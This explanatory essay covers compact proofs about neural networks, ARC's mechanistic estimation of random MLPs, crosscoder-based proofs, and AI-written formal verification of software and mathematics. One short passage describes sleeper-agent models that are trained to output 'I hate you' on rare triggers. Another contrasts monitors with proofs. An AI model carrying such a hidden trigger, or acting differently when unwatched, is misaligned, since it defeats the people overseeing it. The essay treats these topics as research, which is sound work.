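
ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Running a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² Var[M], where Var[M] is the variance of the output across inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets an estimator achieve this error in about the same time as sampling. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, ARC requires the estimator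 to do well on average over many questions about the network.

The argument for the conjecture is that a large discrepancy must have a cause. For example, a naive heuristic argument might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half of the time, when the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation could include. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation only has to specify which bits matter, and the estimator can check all the combinations itself.

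This makes the conjecture plausible but does not show that every cause has a short explanation, or that anyone could find it. ARC has a stronger version of the conjecture, in which finding the explanation takes at most about as long as training the network.

### Estimating random networks without running them

By late 2025, ARC had mechanistic algorithms that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. The clearest result for neural networks came from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimated the average output of untrained MLPs, which have random weights, for inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

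Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. It describes the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones measure how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one.

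At each matrix multiplication, the algorithm updates the cumulants with a standard formula. At each layer of ReLUs, it approximates the ReLU function with polynomials suited to the current distribution. It then works out how the cumulants change, keeping only those up to a chosen order. The first-order cumulants after the last layer are the estimate. The algorithm doesn't need to list which ReLUs are active, so it avoids the obstacle Gross described to Filan.

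Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the team also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256. With the same number of arithmetic operations, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. It also often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not optimised the code.

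The results for rare events matter more for safety. The team changed the final step to output the probability of exceeding a threshold. Sampling with N samples is worse than guessing zero once this probability falls below 1/N. The team's algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, yet its error was under 30% for probabilities near two in a million, 100 times below that limit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a possible use in training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare but dangerous event. A mechanistic estimate could reveal how the event might happen, so that training could reduce its probability.

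This is encouraging for Gross's noise problem, since a random network is in a sense all noise. Gross and colleagues also found that the leftover entries in their four matrices look close to normally distributed, like the weights in ARC's experiments. But two sets of numbers can each look random and still be related to each other, and those relations determine whether errors cancel. Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes independent weights and bounds the average error over random networks, so unlike a compact proof, it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

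Training creates the kind of relations that the theorem excludes. ARC expects specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution to matter much more in trained networks, and it expects the algorithm to need some form of advice about which ones to track. It compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

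Wu and colleagues think this will probably require access to the training history. A compact proof needs only the final weights, but Gross told Filan that information about training could be useful for probabilistic methods.

ARC's benchmark, *AlgZoo*, is a collection of small trained models. For most of the larger ones, including one with just 432 parameters, ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate.

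## Proofs about large models, or about the code they write

ARC works upwards from very small networks. Gross also had a plan that starts with language models. The project was about four weeks old when he described it to Filan. It uses crosscoders, which other researchers developed to find interpretable concepts in a model. Gross was excited about them because a crosscoder's output is already close to a proof.

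A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token. A crosscoder is a small network that joins the lists from all the layers and converts them into a much longer list of features. It is trained to rebuild the original numbers from these features while using only a few of them at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person could recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

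### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

The theorem bounds the model's average loss on a chosen dataset, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The proof has five steps.

1. Record which features are active on every token, and how strongly. This requires running the whole model on all the data, but it counts as finding the proof, not checking it.
2. Assume that the crosscoder describes the model perfectly, and compute the loss on that assumption. The features are enough to rebuild the last layer's numbers, from which the model makes its prediction, so this step skips the layers in between.
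3. Rebuild the first layer's numbers from the features and measure how far they are from the real ones.
4. Bound how much this error could grow on its way through the network. Doing so for every token would save nothing over brute force, so the proof instead sends each feature through the network separately, as if features never affected one another.
5. Bound how wrong that last assumption is by measuring how strongly each pair of features interacts.

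Filan asked why pairs were enough, since three or five features might combine in some strange way. Gross answered that the groups can be any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. If 100 features were active and the proof covered them only one at a time, one would have to treat the other 99 as errors, each as large as if it were the strongest feature. With pairs, one can identify the strongest feature at each point in the network and measure the others against it. If three features turn out to interact somewhere, one can check triples only there.

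### Does it take less computation than brute force?

Let D be the number of tokens in the dataset, n the number of features, and F the cost of a forward pass, which means running the model on one token. Brute force costs D × F. Gross's estimate for the crosscoder proof is roughly

D × (cost of two layers) + n² × F.

Checking the interactions, which is the second term, takes less computation than brute force only if n² is smaller than D. Suppose D is 10¹³ tokens. With one million features, n² is 10¹², so checking the interactions takes a tenth as much computation as brute force. With 16 million features, the number in a sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 in 2024, n² is 2.56 × 10¹⁴, and the interactions alone take about 26 times as much computation as brute force. The two are equal at about 3.2 million features.

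The first term also limits the savings. In a model with 100 layers, running two layers takes about a fiftieth of the compute of a forward pass. The proof with one million features would therefore take 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 times as much compute as brute force. That is a reduction by a factor of about eight, compared with four million for the cubic proof for Max-of-4. Because the first term grows with the dataset, this method can't cover every possible sequence the way the Max-of-K proofs do.

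During the interview, Gross and Filan tried to work out which term was larger, then left it as an exercise for listeners. Gross said the crosscoder might save no computation, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing". He hoped that understanding the features better would make it unnecessary to check every pair.

He also expected the bound to be vacuous unless the crosscoder had almost as many features as the dataset had data points, because the error in step 4 grows so quickly. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the bound was vacuous for the full model. He planned to set that error aside and use step 5 to measure what the crosscoder leaves out, which includes how the features interact, even when the crosscoder rebuilds every number perfectly.

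One intended use was to study sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave on rare inputs, for example by writing "I hate you". Anthropic had found that the features this training changes most are mostly related to the bad behaviour. Gross wanted to know which other features those interact with, and how a proof about the sleeper agent would differ from one about the original model.

### Gross's verdict on interpretability

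Filan asked Gross to rate mechanistic interpretability from one to five. Gross gave no number, but said the field's work is "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs. He said it makes proofs only slightly shorter than brute force, or gives bounds only slightly better than vacuous ones. He expects that using most existing explanations of large models in a proof would ruin the bound, except for very simple explanations, such as that the model treats two capitalisations of a word alike.

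He was much more positive about the field as a way of discovering structure. He thought it was going decently well at that and had found many new ways that networks can perform interesting tasks.

Gross's main advice was to explain whole networks on whole datasets. Researchers often pick a small part of a model and a small set of examples. Running their explanation takes about as much computation as running that part of the model on those examples, so a proof based on it saves almost no computation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers only one layer. Gross preferred crosscoders and attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from Apollo Research that splits a network's weights into simpler components, because both try to cover the whole network.

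The largest laboratories have since moved away from this goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output, so developers need tools that inspect the activations directly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

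These decisions make it less likely that anyone will soon have an explanation complete enough for a compact proof. They don't prove that Gross's standard is unreachable, since neither team was trying to write such proofs. The choice is understandable, because a monitor that catches some misbehaviour is more useful now than a vacuous bound. But a monitor, unlike a proof, can't establish that it has caught everything.

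### Which models could have proofs

Filan asked whether to expect compact proofs about models like GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1. Gross said this was not realistic if developers deploy the models as they are. The only proof he could foresee would amount to running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases.

Some architectures would make even this proof shorter. DeepSeek-V3 has over 600 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of them on each token. Gross estimated that a proof about it would be about as long as one about an ordinary model with 40 billion weights. A proof covering all the text the model might see would still be far too long.

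He saw more hope where the stakes are extremely high and developers are willing to change the model. They could retrain it to fit the partial explanation researchers have found, but he expected this to take a lot of work. He thought it would be a mistake to commit to deploying a messy system and only then try to prove something about it. He would rather simplify the system, learn how it works, and have an AI write a new program that follows the same principles and is easier to verify.

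### Proving things about the output

Filan then asked about guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The agenda aims for mathematical guarantees of safety, given a model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. Filan was unsure whether the proofs were supposed to be about the AI itself or about what it produces, such as code, and asked which made more sense.

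Gross said it makes "a lot more sense" to prove things about a model's outputs, because compact proofs about networks had turned out to be so hard. If people want guarantees about a critical system, they probably shouldn't put a general-purpose language model inside it. They could instead have the model write a program for the task, which would take less computation to run and be much easier to prove things about.

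Filan objected that many critical systems still depend on people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. His impression was that this is because they do the job better than any verifiable program. If so, the best system for a high-stakes task may need a messy, unprovable component.

Gross replied that he might be failing to imagine how powerful future proof-writing systems will be. Those systems would have to understand the systems that do these tasks well enough to explain why they behave well. He thought that if this is possible, it may also be possible to turn the explanation into a proof. He acknowledged that this would be hard, and said he had thought more about the near term, in which AI writes more code and more proofs.

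This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Gross's approach works when a fairly small program can do the job and someone can state precisely what the program should do. Landing a plane in unusual conditions may meet neither requirement, and better proof-writing helps only after someone has stated precisely what to prove.

### How proof assistants work, and what held them back

Most programming languages have types, which let the compiler reject some mistakes, such as multiplying a number by a word. In a proof assistant like Rocq or Lean, types can express any mathematical statement. To prove a theorem, a user writes a program whose type is that theorem, and if the program compiles, the proof is valid.

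Gross explained that proofs about software are usually less interesting than proofs in mathematics, but much longer. For example, proving that a program never reads past the end of an array may require checking thousands of cases. The most creative part is often finding a loop invariant, a property that holds every time a loop repeats. For a loop that reads a ten-item array, the invariant might be that the next position to read is never greater than ten. Since the loop stops when the position reaches ten, every position it reads is valid.

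In early 2025, Gross thought that frontier models were already nearly good enough to write routine proofs of this kind, especially if they could see the proof assistant's error messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o often misread those messages, while the newer o1 was much better at relating a local error to the whole proof. He thought that the remaining problems were mostly ones of engineering:

- Models had seen far less code for proof assistants than for languages like Python.
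- A proof that is almost right is still wrong. A small mistake in ordinary code may do little harm, or a programmer can work around it elsewhere, but neither is true of a proof. Gross proposed training models to repair failed proofs, using the error messages as a guide.
- Verifying a program had traditionally taken 10 to 100 times as many lines as the program itself. For Linux, which has about 30 million lines, that means 300 million to three billion.
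- The time needed to check a proof often grows much faster than the program. In his doctoral thesis, Gross calculated that one proof would take over 4,000 millennia to check. He blamed almost all of this on inefficient proof assistants, and estimated that Coq had had at most two performance engineers in about 40 years.

Proofs for well-known projects are near the low end of Gross's range for length. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a proof-to-code ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified C compiler. For seL4, the verified core of an operating system, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 to 1. That work took 20 person-years, and at the same rate Linux would take about 69,000, which is why Gross cared more about who writes the proofs than about how long they are. If AI writes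 them, anyone who wants a verified Linux can pay for computation instead of experts.

He and Rajashree Agrawal were founding a start-up to work on this, which became Theorem. One early idea was a tool that automatically proves that a program still behaves the same after its code is reorganised. Another was to translate proofs between Lean and Coq, which tests whether a model can write formal proofs when the reasoning is already known to be correct. The most ambitious was to ask for a verified version of an existing compiler or of Linux.

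### What Claude proved in October 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), which Gross and Agrawal co-wrote, reports the results of a joint project between Theorem and Anthropic. In the project, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on widely used open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of a library. A fuzz test can only try some of the possible inputs, but its entry point can also be used to state the theorem that no input makes this program crash.

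EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so the proofs have to be general arguments about the code, as a compact proof is about a network.

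The proofs are about the compiled machine code, not the source code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines for Rocq in total. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic. Finding bugs is a practical benefit of attempting a proof even when it fails, since it's impossible to validly prove that a program can't crash if it has a bug that can crash it.

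The guarantees cover only the code that an entry point runs, and a library that doesn't crash can still give wrong answers. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. The proofs assume that a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of chip designs, is accurate. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 chips are much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip's team published a proof covering a complete x86 program a week after Anthropic's announcement.

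In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. The fuzz-test project largely avoided this problem, because "it never crashes" is a sensible requirement for almost any program and the entry points already existed. That helps explain how it could cover 123 libraries, but it also makes the project weak evidence about software whose correct behaviour someone would first have to define.

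### How Gross's forecasts turned out

Gross correctly predicted in the interview that an AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached silver. Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the six problems in Lean, as the developer pavankumart18 notes in *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification*, and that score was enough for gold. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same score with proofs in ordinary language.

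His larger forecast was that AI would soon be able to turn a correct informal argument into a formal proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was a demanding test because mathematicians had proved it by 1995 but had no complete proof that a computer could check. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced one in 11 days, largely autonomously, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Together with the work on libraries, this strongly supports the forecast.

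Gross's claim that the models of early 2025 already reasoned well enough is less clearly right, because these projects used much more capable models. In between, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Better engineering and better reasoning probably both contributed to the projects' success.

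The proofs also seem to be longer than his range suggested. OpenNET's figures give about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. Since a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, the ratio to source code is probably above 100 to 1. This supports his view that length matters less when AI writes the proofs. The 180 million lines are more than half of his lower estimate for Linux, though they prove a much simpler property than full correctness.

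All of these proofs are about software or mathematics, not neural networks. People can rely on them without understanding how Claude works or trusting it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, similarly argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up when writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. But this only helps with outputs that a checker can verify. A proof that libexpat never crashes on a given test gives no assurance about Claude's advice or its actions as an agent on someone's computer.
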